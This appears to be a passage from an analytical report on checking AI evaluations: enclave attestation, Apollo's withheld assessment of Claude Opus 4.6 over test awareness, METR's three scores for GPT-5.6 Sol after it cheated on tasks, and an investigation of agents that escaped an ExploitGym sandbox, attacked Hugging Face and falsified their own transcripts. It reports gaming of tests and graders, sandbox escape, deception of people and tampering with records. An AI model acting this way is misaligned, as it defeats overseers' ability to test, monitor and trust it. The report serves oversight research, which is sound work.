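The developer first publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the weights without disclosing them. It then expresses the model's calculation as a very large set of equations and runs the model on the test questions. Finally, it proves that some set of weights matching the commitment satisfies the equations and gives the stated answers. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or running the model. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South et al., 2024) applied this to benchmarks, combining proofs about individual answers into a certificate that a model with fixed,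 private weights had reached a stated score on public data.

A proof of this kind would have hidden Gemini's weights from AVERI but not AVERI's questions from Google, because the developer has to run the model to produce the proof and so normally sees the questions. Hiding both with mathematics alone requires other techniques, such as calculating directly on encrypted data.

The other obstacle is the amount of computing required. Every arithmetic operation in the model has to enter the proof, which takes far more computing than running the model, and large language models perform billions of operations for each word. Trask and colleagues say that an enclave adds less than 5% to the computing. They take this figure from a 2023 NVIDIA publication about the H100 and do not report a measurement from the pilot, but the gap between the two methods is so wide that a more exact figure would hardly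 matter.

Enclaves have their own scaling problem. Flash-Lite fitted on one graphics processor, but the largest models have trillions of parameters and need many machines with encrypted connections between them. Nobody involved in the pilot has yet shown such a setup working for a model of that size. For now, Trask and colleagues find that legal agreements and code review are a bigger burden than computing. They would like attestation to become as routine as the padlock icon in a web browser.

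A zero-knowledge proof would still leave the same doubts about whether the test was valid and whether customers get the tested weights. But an expert could check the proof years later without the original machine, which would be a clear advantage as evidence.

### What a court or regulator could check afterwards

At the end of the procedure, the parties shut down the enclave and the chip destroys the memory key. Any records a court might later want therefore have to be kept outside the enclave.

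Regrading would be the easiest check. An expert would need AVERI's questions, the model's answers, the grading criteria and the original grades, but not Google's help. A cross-examiner would ask about versions, because Trask and colleagues refer to AILuminate's "AIRR 1.0" when they describe the questions and "AIRR 1.4" when they describe the criteria. These may be the correct versions of two different things.

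The expert would also need to know that the answers were the same ones that left the enclave. Only AVERI decrypted them, so Google could allege that AVERI had changed or dropped some. AVERI could rebut that allegation if the enclave had signed the answers with a key tied to the attestation report before releasing them. The signature would help authenticate the file, but it could not show that the answers were typical of Gemini.

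A court could repeat the test only if Google had kept the weights, the code that ran them and the settings for generating answers. The court would also need the same software, and ideally the same type of processor. Language models often give different answers to the same question, so a second run would not reproduce the first word for word, but it could show whether the share of unsafe answers was about the same if the sample was large enough.

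To check the old attestation, the expert would need the signed report, the random number that AVERI sent, the certificates and the expected hashes. Outsiders cannot rebuild the operating system exactly, so the expert would have to compare the report with Google's published hashes and would want proof that nobody had changed them since. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) recommends verifiable transparency logs for this kind of purpose, along with open-source code, reproducible builds and endorsement statements. If an independent body had logged the hashes in August 2026, the expert would not have to rely on Google's copy.

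A regulator with the power to inspect both sides could do all of this in private, and could also compare the tested weights with the deployed ones, which AVERI could not do. Secrecy would be harder to keep in a trial. If somebody used AVERI's findings against Google, Google would be entitled to challenge them, and its experts would have to read the questions to do so. A protective order could restrict the questions to outside experts who agree not to pass them on to Google's engineers. MLCommons could also retire the disputed questions and release them to both sides, since it keeps reserve sets to rotate in.

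Even complete records would show only how one model answered one set of questions. MINT Research presents the pilot as a working design for the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose. But those audits also examine a company's safety practices, and an enclave cannot show whether staff follow those practices.

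## Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol: tests that the model recognises or cheats

An enclave can keep test questions out of a model's training data, but a model can still recognise a test it has never seen. It can then behave well because it is being tested, or look for a way to cheat. In 2026, test recognition led Apollo Research to withhold an assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and cheating left METR with three very different scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

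### Apollo's withheld assessment

Apollo received an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 (a version saved partway through training) on 24 January 2026 and a second checkpoint two days later. Its findings appear in a short statement it co-wrote for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on the model. In preliminary tests, Apollo found no "egregious misalignment" but saw "high levels of verbalized evaluation awareness", meaning the model often wrote that it might be in a test. Apollo thought it could learn little more without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop. It therefore gave no formal assessment, and the statement says the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

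Neither company has published the percentage that "high levels" refers to, the list of tests or the number of days Apollo spent on them. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* dates this assessment to 5 February, so Apollo had at most 12 days for it.

Opus 4.6's outputs referred to the test, and Apollo had too little time to find out how much that mattered. Awareness alone does not explain the decision, because Apollo did assess Meta's Muse Spark that spring, despite observing its highest rate of evaluation awareness in any model. In July Apollo also reached a conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol, finding no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the comparison models.

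A financial auditor in this position would probably disclaim an opinion, because a model's ability to recognise tests casts doubt on all its good results. An auditor who disclaims an opinion on a set of accounts may not give a clean opinion on one part of them, and Apollo followed the same logic when it told readers not to be reassured by the absence of egregious misalignment. But auditors usually disclaim because records are missing, whereas Apollo had the model's answers and could not tell what they meant, so more documents from Anthropic might not have helped.

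The UK AI Security Institute had only three working days with an early version of Opus 4.6 but still reported a finding. It asked the model to help with safety research in a simulated AI company and saw no sabotage. It warned that the model might behave differently when a real opportunity arose, might sabotage work extremely rarely, or might wait until it was confident of escaping notice. This is closer to a qualified opinion, and it is defensible because "no sabotage on our tasks" is a fact that readers can discount for themselves.

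The institute's figures show why a reader should discount it. Opus 4.6 was better than two older models at recognising tests but less likely to mention them. It mentioned evaluation in 2.3% of interactions, against 11.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 11.0% for Opus 4.5. When the institute showed it two conversations and asked which was the test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, against 62% for Sonnet 4.5 and 72% for Opus 4.5.

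### Why good behaviour in a recognised test is weak evidence

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. A ratio of 1 means the observation favours neither.

In this invented example, an evaluator tests a model that is either safe or dangerous in ten scenarios where it could do harm. A safe model behaves well in 99% of scenarios. A dangerous model behaves well in 50% of the scenarios it thinks are real and 99% of those it recognises as tests. If the dangerous model never recognises a test, one good result has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.50, or about 2, in favour of safety, and ten independent good results have a combined ratio of about 926. If it always recognises tests, the ratio is 0.99/0.99, which stays at 1 however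 many scenarios the evaluator adds. The numbers in the table are also invented and assume a 10% initial chance that the model is dangerous.

| When a dangerous model recognises the tests | Likelihood ratio after ten good results | Remaining chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Never | About 926 | About 0.01% |
| In 80% of scenarios, independently of one another | About 2.8 | About 3.8% |
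| All ten together with 80% probability, otherwise none | About 1.25 | About 8.2% |
| Always | 1 | 10% |

Scenarios from one evaluator tend to share software and style, so a model that recognises one as a test may well recognise the rest. In that case the ratio cannot exceed 1/0.8, or 1.25, however many good results there are.

Bad behaviour in a test is still informative. Andon Labs ran Opus 4.6 in a simulated vending-machine business, where it colluded on prices and lied to customers about refunds. This would not be reassuring even if the model suspected a test. However, a model may treat an obvious simulation as a game, and the instructions had told Opus 4.6 to do what it takes to maximise profits.

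The real effect of recognition is usually smaller than in the example. Apollo and OpenAI measured it by editing the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model, then letting the model continue. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that the rate of covert actions (deliberately withholding or distorting relevant information) rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed passages about evaluation. When they inserted such passages into other runs, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%, so recognising the test reduced the misconduct but did not eliminate it.

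Other models seem less affected. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments by Knecht and colleagues in which the same kind of editing had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* found an effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities. An evaluator would have to measure the effect for each model, the kind of work Apollo had no time to do on Opus 4.6.

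### How often models recognise tests

In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo researcher Marius Hobbhahn (2025) recalled that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the first model Apollo saw mention unprompted that it might be in a test, in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases. Apollo and OpenAI then compared two checkpoints from one large reinforcement learning run at OpenAI, and the rate rose from 2% in the early checkpoint to 20.6% in the late one.

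OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the model's awareness of being tested increased with both ordinary capability training and anti-scheming training, though neither was meant to teach it about tests. Early in the anti-scheming work, the researchers filtered out examples that mentioned evaluation, but awareness still rose. The late checkpoint also regularly searched its files for the script that would grade it. A model that finds this script can use it to tailor its work to the grader or to cheat.

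The 2026 measurements do not form a single trend because evaluators measured different things. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos Preview, which wrote about being in a test 0.8% of the time but showed internal signs of awareness 6.5% of the time. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined 3,000 answers from each of six open-weight models on MASK, a test of honesty. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and explicit statements were very rare. Meta instead prompted models to judge whether they were in a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.4, GPT-5.4 43.8 and Muse Spark 42.9, although Muse Spark had the highest rate of test awareness Apollo had recorded.

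A model's writing is evidently a poor guide to what it can recognise. If a model writes less often that it is being tested, as Opus 4.6 did compared with Opus 4.5, this may mean only that evaluators have lost a warning sign.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had trouble evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 because the model cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

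METR was trying to estimate Sol's time horizon, which eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) describes as a measure of task length in human working time, not of how long the model can keep running. The answer depended on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | What the rule assumes | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
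| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | The model could not have done the task honestly | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | The remaining attempts are representative | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Exploiting a bug is as good as solving the task | More than 270 hours | None given |

In a hypothetical set of ten attempts at a long task, the model cheats in five, fails honestly in four and succeeds honestly in one. Its success rate is 10% if cheating counts as failure, 20% if METR discards the cheating attempts, and 60% if cheating counts as success. METR fits its curve to rates like these across the whole suite, so a few long tasks can change the estimate substantially.

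All three assumptions are doubtful. A model may cheat on a task that it could have done honestly, and then the standard rule underestimates its ability. Anthropic found evidence of this after Opus 4.6 took BrowseComp, a test of web research. An improved detector flagged 11 unintended solutions in the version with several agents working together. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those 11 problems, and the model still got eight right. Closing the loophole and repeating the task is better than any of METR's rules, but it takes more work, and the model may find another loophole.

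Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, and the interval stretched to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Discarding them would have done little harm if the model had cheated at random. Counting the exploits as successes gave a figure far outside the range where METR trusts its suite. Finding an exploit takes skill, which matters a great deal to anyone worried about hacking, but it does not show that the model can do the software project in the task.

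METR considered none of the figures a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, and the difference comes from how METR treated the cheating. Even 11.3 hours may be too high, because any cheating METR missed was counted as an honest success. METR also thinks the wording of the tasks and prompts can influence how often a model cheats. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the standard rule would put Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos, a ranking that warrants the same caution.

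METR still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art. It doubted that Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based these judgements on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI, so they depend more on the company's evidence than METR's evaluation of GPT-5 did. METR's conclusion is also weaker than OpenAI's, because the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts Sol below "High", a lower threshold than "Critical".

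METR was somewhat reassured that Sol cheated fairly openly and that OpenAI's monitoring of internal use had caught incidents, which the company then shared. This suggested to METR that worse tendencies would also be noticed. The inference is reasonable but limited, because monitors catch careless misconduct most easily. The incidents included attempts to tell another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR accepted that a future model with far fewer visible faults might worry it more, because the model might just be hiding them.

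Sol tried to game one of Apollo's tests for sandbagging, but it sometimes misread the test's purpose. Forkast reports that in about 70% of the samples where it did, Sol was completely wrong about what Apollo was measuring. Its strategy then failed, but a mistaken guess can still distort a score in a direction that the evaluator will find hard to predict.

### More realistic tests and evidence from real use

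The obvious remedy is a test that the model mistakes for real work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used simulations in which the model assisted researchers at a frontier AI company. They also measured whether the models could distinguish these simulations from deployment, which gives readers some idea of how realistic the simulations were.

A test scenario sometimes has to match a model's false beliefs to seem real. Hobbhahn recalled a scenario about the successor to an OpenAI model in the o4-mini series. The model would not accept that anything was called "o4" or "o5" and insisted that the next model had to be GPT-5, so Apollo had to change the whole setup. Hobbhahn also worried that any fix might only hide the model's awareness of being tested. If an evaluator keeps revising a test until the model stops mentioning that it is being tested,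 the model may still recognise the test without saying so.

Evidence from real use partly avoids the problem of models recognising tests. OpenAI and Apollo trained o3 to avoid scheming, and its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in their tests. On a separate set of conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, its rate of deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI cautions that the two measures are not directly comparable, but names awareness of the tests as a possible reason for the difference.

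Ordinary conversations rarely give a model the chance to do something catastrophic, and deployment provides evidence only after the risk has begun. Outside evaluators also depend on the developer to record and share incidents, and on the agents not to alter the records. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

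### Looking inside the model

As a language model runs, its intermediate results take the form of long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can sometimes detect a concept in them that the model never puts into words. Anthropic recorded Opus 4.6's activations for pairs of prompts, one describing a test and the other not, and subtracted one set from the other. The difference gave a direction associated with testing, and Anthropic could then push the model's activations in the opposite direction while it ran.

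Anthropic tried four of these directions in its automated audits. One moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse. Opus 4.6 then behaved worse than an unmodified Opus 4.5 but still better than Sonnet 4.5. In tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes, misconduct stayed near zero.

This is better evidence than the same scores without the intervention, but the intervention was incomplete. On the blackmail test, Anthropic found that unwritten awareness remained fairly common, and a much stronger intervention would have degraded the model's output. Anthropic also noted that suspicion of a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, so suppressing it could make the model look less safe than it is. The measurement of unwritten awareness is partly circular, because the tool that estimated it was a retrained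 early version of Opus 4.6 and another Claude model graded the tool's output.

Outside evaluators usually cannot do this work. In their joint post of May 2026, Apollo Research and AVERI argued that they should assume models always recognise tests and that this materially affects the results of any test based only on inputs and outputs. They asked for the raw chain of thought, the ability to retrain the model, versions with fewer safeguards, and activations. If a developer suppresses test awareness in its own evaluations, they want outsiders to be able to do the same. Apollo has an interest in this, since it would receive the access. Its assumption is also stronger than the small effects in some models warrant. The case for equal access does not depend on that assumption, because a developer that considers a technique necessary for its own safety tests can hardly expect outsiders to test without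 it.

The main objection to deeper access is security. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) support such access but warn that remote evaluations are exposed to model theft, manipulation and leaks, including by nation states. METR, an evaluator, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its public-facing systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. The joint post addresses the objection in one paragraph, which suggests protected, isolated test environments and leaves the details to future research.

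The objection is much stronger against handing over a copy of the model than against letting an evaluator examine it on the developer's machines. Tlaie and Farrell call the second arrangement "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator can run any analysis without copying the model's parameters. They recommend combining it with secure enclaves, strict on-site protocols and contracts. OpenAI has since agreed to give Goodfire deep access to its internal models, so developers evidently do not always consider the risk prohibitive. The evaluator would still have to trust that the developer's system returned accurate activations from the right model, because hardware attestation alone, as in the Google pilot, would not identify the weights.

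## The Hugging Face investigation: records altered by the agents under investigation

Some of the agents under investigation for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had altered their own transcripts, so investigators could not assume that the transcripts showed what the agents had done. Evaluators usually make that assumption, even though a transcript may leave a model's reasons unclear.

OpenAI had been testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and bring back a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. From 8 July, agents left each other messages in a shared store of software packages and reached the internet through a flaw in the store.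 Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July.

OpenAI then let in three outside investigators: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, who was under contract to METR. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimated that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

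### What the investigators could see

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had permission to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark contributed. OpenAI had requested the last question.

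OpenAI also chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. That period left out the training runs since May, in which agents had first used such message boards, and the days after 13 July, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage or how well the company responded.

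The investigators could not query the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not put the model in a similar situation to see whether it would do the same again or something worse.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought and over 70,000 messages and files from the board, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data.

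Readers see far less than the investigators did. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI let them print only thirty of the more than 100 raw chain-of-thought excerpts in their private report to the company. The investigators paraphrased others and marked some phrases whose meaning they were unsure of. Cotra has argued that evaluators should publish enough evidence for outside scientists to form their own judgement, and scientists cannot do that from a paraphrase.

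### Why they went back twice

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. The investigators began on 29 July with a partial reconstruction of the board and about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more, and OpenAI gave them about 200 more transcripts, then the board's full set of messages late on the last day. In their first draft, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions, because they did not know how OpenAI had assembled the data or what was missing.

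The investigators proposed a broader dataset, but told OpenAI that they could publish sooner with the existing one if they described its gaps. OpenAI chose to publish sooner and invited them back on 5 August to clear up their questions. During that visit, they tested how complete the transcripts were by taking 100 random messages from the board and searching for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated coverage at roughly 30%.

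OpenAI invited the investigators back again on 15 August and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. It had picked the earlier transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, which would tend to favour the agents most deeply involved. This time it used a simple text search for transcripts in which agents had interacted with the main board. The investigators could now trace 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent in the dataset, and 93 of them to the exact action. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's relevant activity, but that these transcripts recorded only a bit more than 90% of that activity, because many had stretches missing.

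On the third visit, the investigators also discovered for the first time that agents had falsified some of the transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed the falsification, and readers would not have known about it if the investigators had published their first or second draft.

The completeness test starts from messages on the main board, so it cannot detect an agent that took part in the attack without writing there. Wijk and colleagues found that agents also communicated through other channels, though their searches suggested that these carried a small minority of the traffic.

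### How much was falsified

About 7% of the transcripts contain false entries, so the record does not always match what the agents did. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, and they could simply have submitted it. They altered the record because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check that they had obtained the flag through the specified flaw. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI ran no such check, but the false entries might have misled the investigators themselves.

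The 7% is at least 96 transcripts in which the investigators found clear evidence. It is a minimum because their automated search missed some cases that they later found by other means, including one by the agent that founded the message board. If the search caught four out of five obvious cases, there were about 120, or 9% of the transcripts. The investigators can't make the same correction for subtle cases, because nobody knows what share of those the search would catch.

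All the falsification the investigators found was small in scale and easy to spot. The agents were mostly testing whether it could be done, and they often remarked on the result in their chain of thought. The investigators argue that falsification good enough to escape detection would be a big step beyond these tests, and that they would have expected to see intermediate cases first. They also saw no messages on the board announcing such a success, though they did not search for them thoroughly. This is a reasonable argument, since the agents had shared their earlier advances on the board, but it depends on the agents continuing to write candidly about what they were doing.

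The investigators searched for agents planning to manipulate their own chain of thought and found none. Wijk and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that the agents may have learned not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. If that is right, the accident described earlier, in which OpenAI's graders read the chain of thought of models they were scoring, could harm investigations as well as tests, because an agent that expects someone to score its reasoning has a motive to falsify that too.

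Wijk and colleagues distinguish the transcripts from the log files in each agent's working environment. Agents often edited or deleted the log files, but OpenAI recorded the transcripts separately, so these changes did not affect what the investigators read. Many agents also wanted to remove earlier entries from the transcripts themselves, but the investigators found no case in which an agent had succeeded by 13 July. The false entries they found had been there since OpenAI first recorded the transcripts.

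The message board's contents are harder to verify, partly because of the period OpenAI chose to investigate. By 19 July, agents had administrator rights on the cluster of machines that ran the board, and OpenAI copied its contents on 20 July. The investigators had no transcripts from those last days, so they could not check whether an agent had changed old messages before OpenAI copied them. They think this is unlikely, because agents had little reason to do it and the attempts the investigators saw had failed. Still, OpenAI treated the later break-in as outside the investigation, even though it was directly relevant to whether the evidence for the earlier one was intact.

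### Checking one record against another

The board was the investigators' most useful check on the transcripts. Two of the messages in their final sample came from a part of one agent's work that had been lost from its transcript. The agent later noticed these messages and wrote, in reasoning that survived, that it did not remember sending them.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The investigators estimated these from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, then tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting each one. The median error was 12 seconds, and the worst was about nine hours. The estimates were also within a few minutes of the exact times OpenAI supplied for 20 actions.

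Both the transcripts and the board came from OpenAI, and agents had written both. Hugging Face's records are better corroboration because another company kept them. OpenAI reports that it found stolen credentials among the agents' files, and that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package store while investigating. Agents gained full control of at least one Hugging Face production machine, so these records were not entirely secure from tampering. But to mislead an investigator on this point, the agents would have had to falsify records at both companies and make them match.

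| Finding | Main evidence | Other support | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Transcripts and messages | Hugging Face's own investigation | Almost none |
| About 1,200 agents used the board | Transcripts that mention the board | 99 of 100 sampled messages traced to an agent | Agents that used only other channels may be missing |
| About 700 joined the attack | Sol's classification of the transcripts | About 60% of the board's traffic concerned the attack by the afternoon of 11 July | The total depends on what Sol counted as joining |
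| They mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked | Chain of thought | Messages confirming, before the attack, that agents could generate the flags | They may have had several motives |
| They rarely tried to hide from people | Chain of thought, searched by Sol | OpenAI researchers had the same impression | Agents that kept such plans out of their reasoning would look the same |

The last finding matters most for safety and has the weakest support. The investigators did find some attempts to mislead people, such as harmless-sounding descriptions of malicious changes to Hugging Face's code. They also found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human to what was happening, and none that did.

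### A participant as analyst

A transcript is unreliable if the system under investigation has falsified entries in it. The investigators faced a similar problem when they used a model involved in the attack to help read the transcripts. The three of them had six days to read more than a thousand, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long, so they gave most of the work to AI agents running on that model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the computing for free, and the investigators estimate that it was worth about $400,000.

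Sol was one of the two models under investigation, and 122 of the transcripts in the last dataset were its own. It also made mistakes as an analyst:

- It missed a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time.
- It invented differences between two sets of transcripts.
- Its searches missed some of the falsified entries.
- It drew up a flawed scheme for sorting the board's messages by project. A related model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then applied the scheme and could not reliably tell messages about tampering with transcripts from messages about tricking the scorer.
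- It tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description. The summary by Sol, an AI analyst, did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked a second AI analyst to review the episode, and it suggested that Sol had, if anything, overstated the concern, because the other agents on the board had approved the action. This excuse was worse than Sol's omission because the agents who gave the approval were also taking part in the attack.

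The investigators checked Sol's work by reading many messages and selected parts of transcripts, tracing sampled messages to their authors, improving the instructions they gave, and sending analysts back to questionable episodes. But Sol had chosen most of the passages they read, and some of the follow-up was done by other AI analysts, which may make the same mistakes as the first. The analysts produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators didn't have time to read or use much of the output from three of the twelve searches of the full dataset.

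A better test would be for people to read a random sample of transcripts in full and compare their findings with Sol's. This would give at least a rough idea of how much Sol missed, but each transcript is millions of tokens long, so even a small sample would take a long time to read.

Wijk and colleagues worry that Sol made the agents seem less deceptive than they were, and perhaps more impressive and better coordinated. That is a reason to put less weight on the finding that agents rarely tried to hide from people, and to be somewhat sceptical about how sophisticated their teamwork was. The investigators also could not rule out that Sol had lied to them. They noticed no lies but are not confident they would have caught one.

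Critics asked why the investigators had not used another developer's model, or an open-weight model whose internals researchers could examine. A different model would probably have been less biased towards Sol and its relatives, but OpenAI might well have refused to let a competitor's system process its unreleased model's reasoning. The investigators defend their use of AI by saying they could not have done the work in the time available without it. They concede that a human researcher would have avoided most of Sol's errors, and that they are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can examine by hand.

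### Scope, redaction and independence

Critics welcomed the investigation but thought the team too small and the scope too narrow. They asked why nobody outside OpenAI had examined the later break-in, in which agents gained administrator rights over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the training that had led to the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues list the same exclusions in their report, and add that OpenAI twice invited them back and gave them broader data than it had planned. This extra access answers the complaint about evidence from the period they studied, but not about the choice of period.

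OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The report opens with a statement summarizing the redactions, as METR's Frontier Risk Report does. One passage marked as redacted concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model, which is one of the first things a reader would want to know. OpenAI also commented on the drafts. In response, the investigators corrected errors and changed the structure, emphasis and tone. A change of emphasis can affect what readers conclude even if the report keeps every fact.

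The most serious objection was that no other industry would call this investigation independent, because OpenAI decides whether METR and Redwood Research get access to future incidents. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR relies on good relations with companies. They say they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced their judgement while drafting and negotiating redactions. They still stand by their substantive conclusions, and they took no payment apart from free computing.

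Much of the objection stands despite this reply. But the investigators published findings that OpenAI had little reason to welcome, including the falsified transcripts, the poor coverage of the first datasets and the faults of OpenAI's model as an analyst. The report is good evidence for the claims in it. Its omission of other matters shows little, because OpenAI had excluded many of them in advance.

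### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI published its technical report on the same day. The investigators had not seen it beforehand, and checking its claims was outside their scope. OpenAI had read several drafts of their report and used their work in its own analysis. Both reports also used OpenAI's records, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it looks.

OpenAI covers much that the investigators could not, including several missed warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the package store to communicate, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded some of the models' cheating, which helps explain the behaviour. No outsider has published a check of these findings. They are mostly unflattering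 to OpenAI, which makes them easier to believe than its more favourable claims, one of which is that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the METR and Redwood team as saying the agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked so they could trick it. The second account is more troubling because it suggests the agents were trying to defeat people's checks on them. It is also better supported, since messages on the board show the agents could generate the flags before the attack began.

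The two accounts also seem to conflict over the falsified records. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see", but Wijk and colleagues found false entries in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors read a different record, or if OpenAI was describing other attempts. Anyone relying on those monitors would want to know which explanation is right. OpenAI received a draft with the investigators' new findings on 19 August, a week before publication, so it had time to explain the difference.

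A joint check might have caught a smaller discrepancy. The investigators write that an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on the morning of 10 July, but OpenAI counts 14. The difference hardly affects the conclusions, but an opposing lawyer would use something like it to question both accounts.

OpenAI told the investigators that its switch to a new package store on 6 July erased the earlier messages. But it says in its own report that it preserved the old store's storage when it took the system offline. If the June messages survive there, a later investigator could ask to read them, and they might settle some questions about that month.

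### Proposals for the next investigation

On 28 July, the day before the investigators reached their agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for how outsiders should examine such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR asks developers to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead investigations of the most serious ones, or at least review those investigations in depth. METR argues that the problem extends beyond one company. Its Frontier Risk Report had listed 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

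The Hugging Face investigation met only part of the proposal:

| What METR proposed | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Read complete transcripts, or use the environments to reconstruct events | Most of the relevant transcripts, after the third visit |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers in some depth |
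| Search the training data for similar incidents | Nothing, because the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |
| Find the root cause and judge whether the developer's remedies address it | Nothing, for the same reason |

For the deepest investigations, METR also suggested ablation experiments, in which researchers leave out part of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. It acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. That is a fair defence of what the three did in August, provided someone does the longer investigation afterwards.

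The proposal depends on developers agreeing to it, so investigators must still avoid discouraging future invitations, a problem that Wijk and colleagues describe in their footnote. Some critics want a law giving a neutral body the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have. On 30 September METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the US Senate on the incident, wider patterns in the risks from AI agents, and how to anticipate future incidents.

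An investigator with a legal right of entry would still need records that the agents could not alter. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, published on 6 October, METR argued that developers should treat observability tools, which record and display what AI systems do, as security-critical infrastructure.

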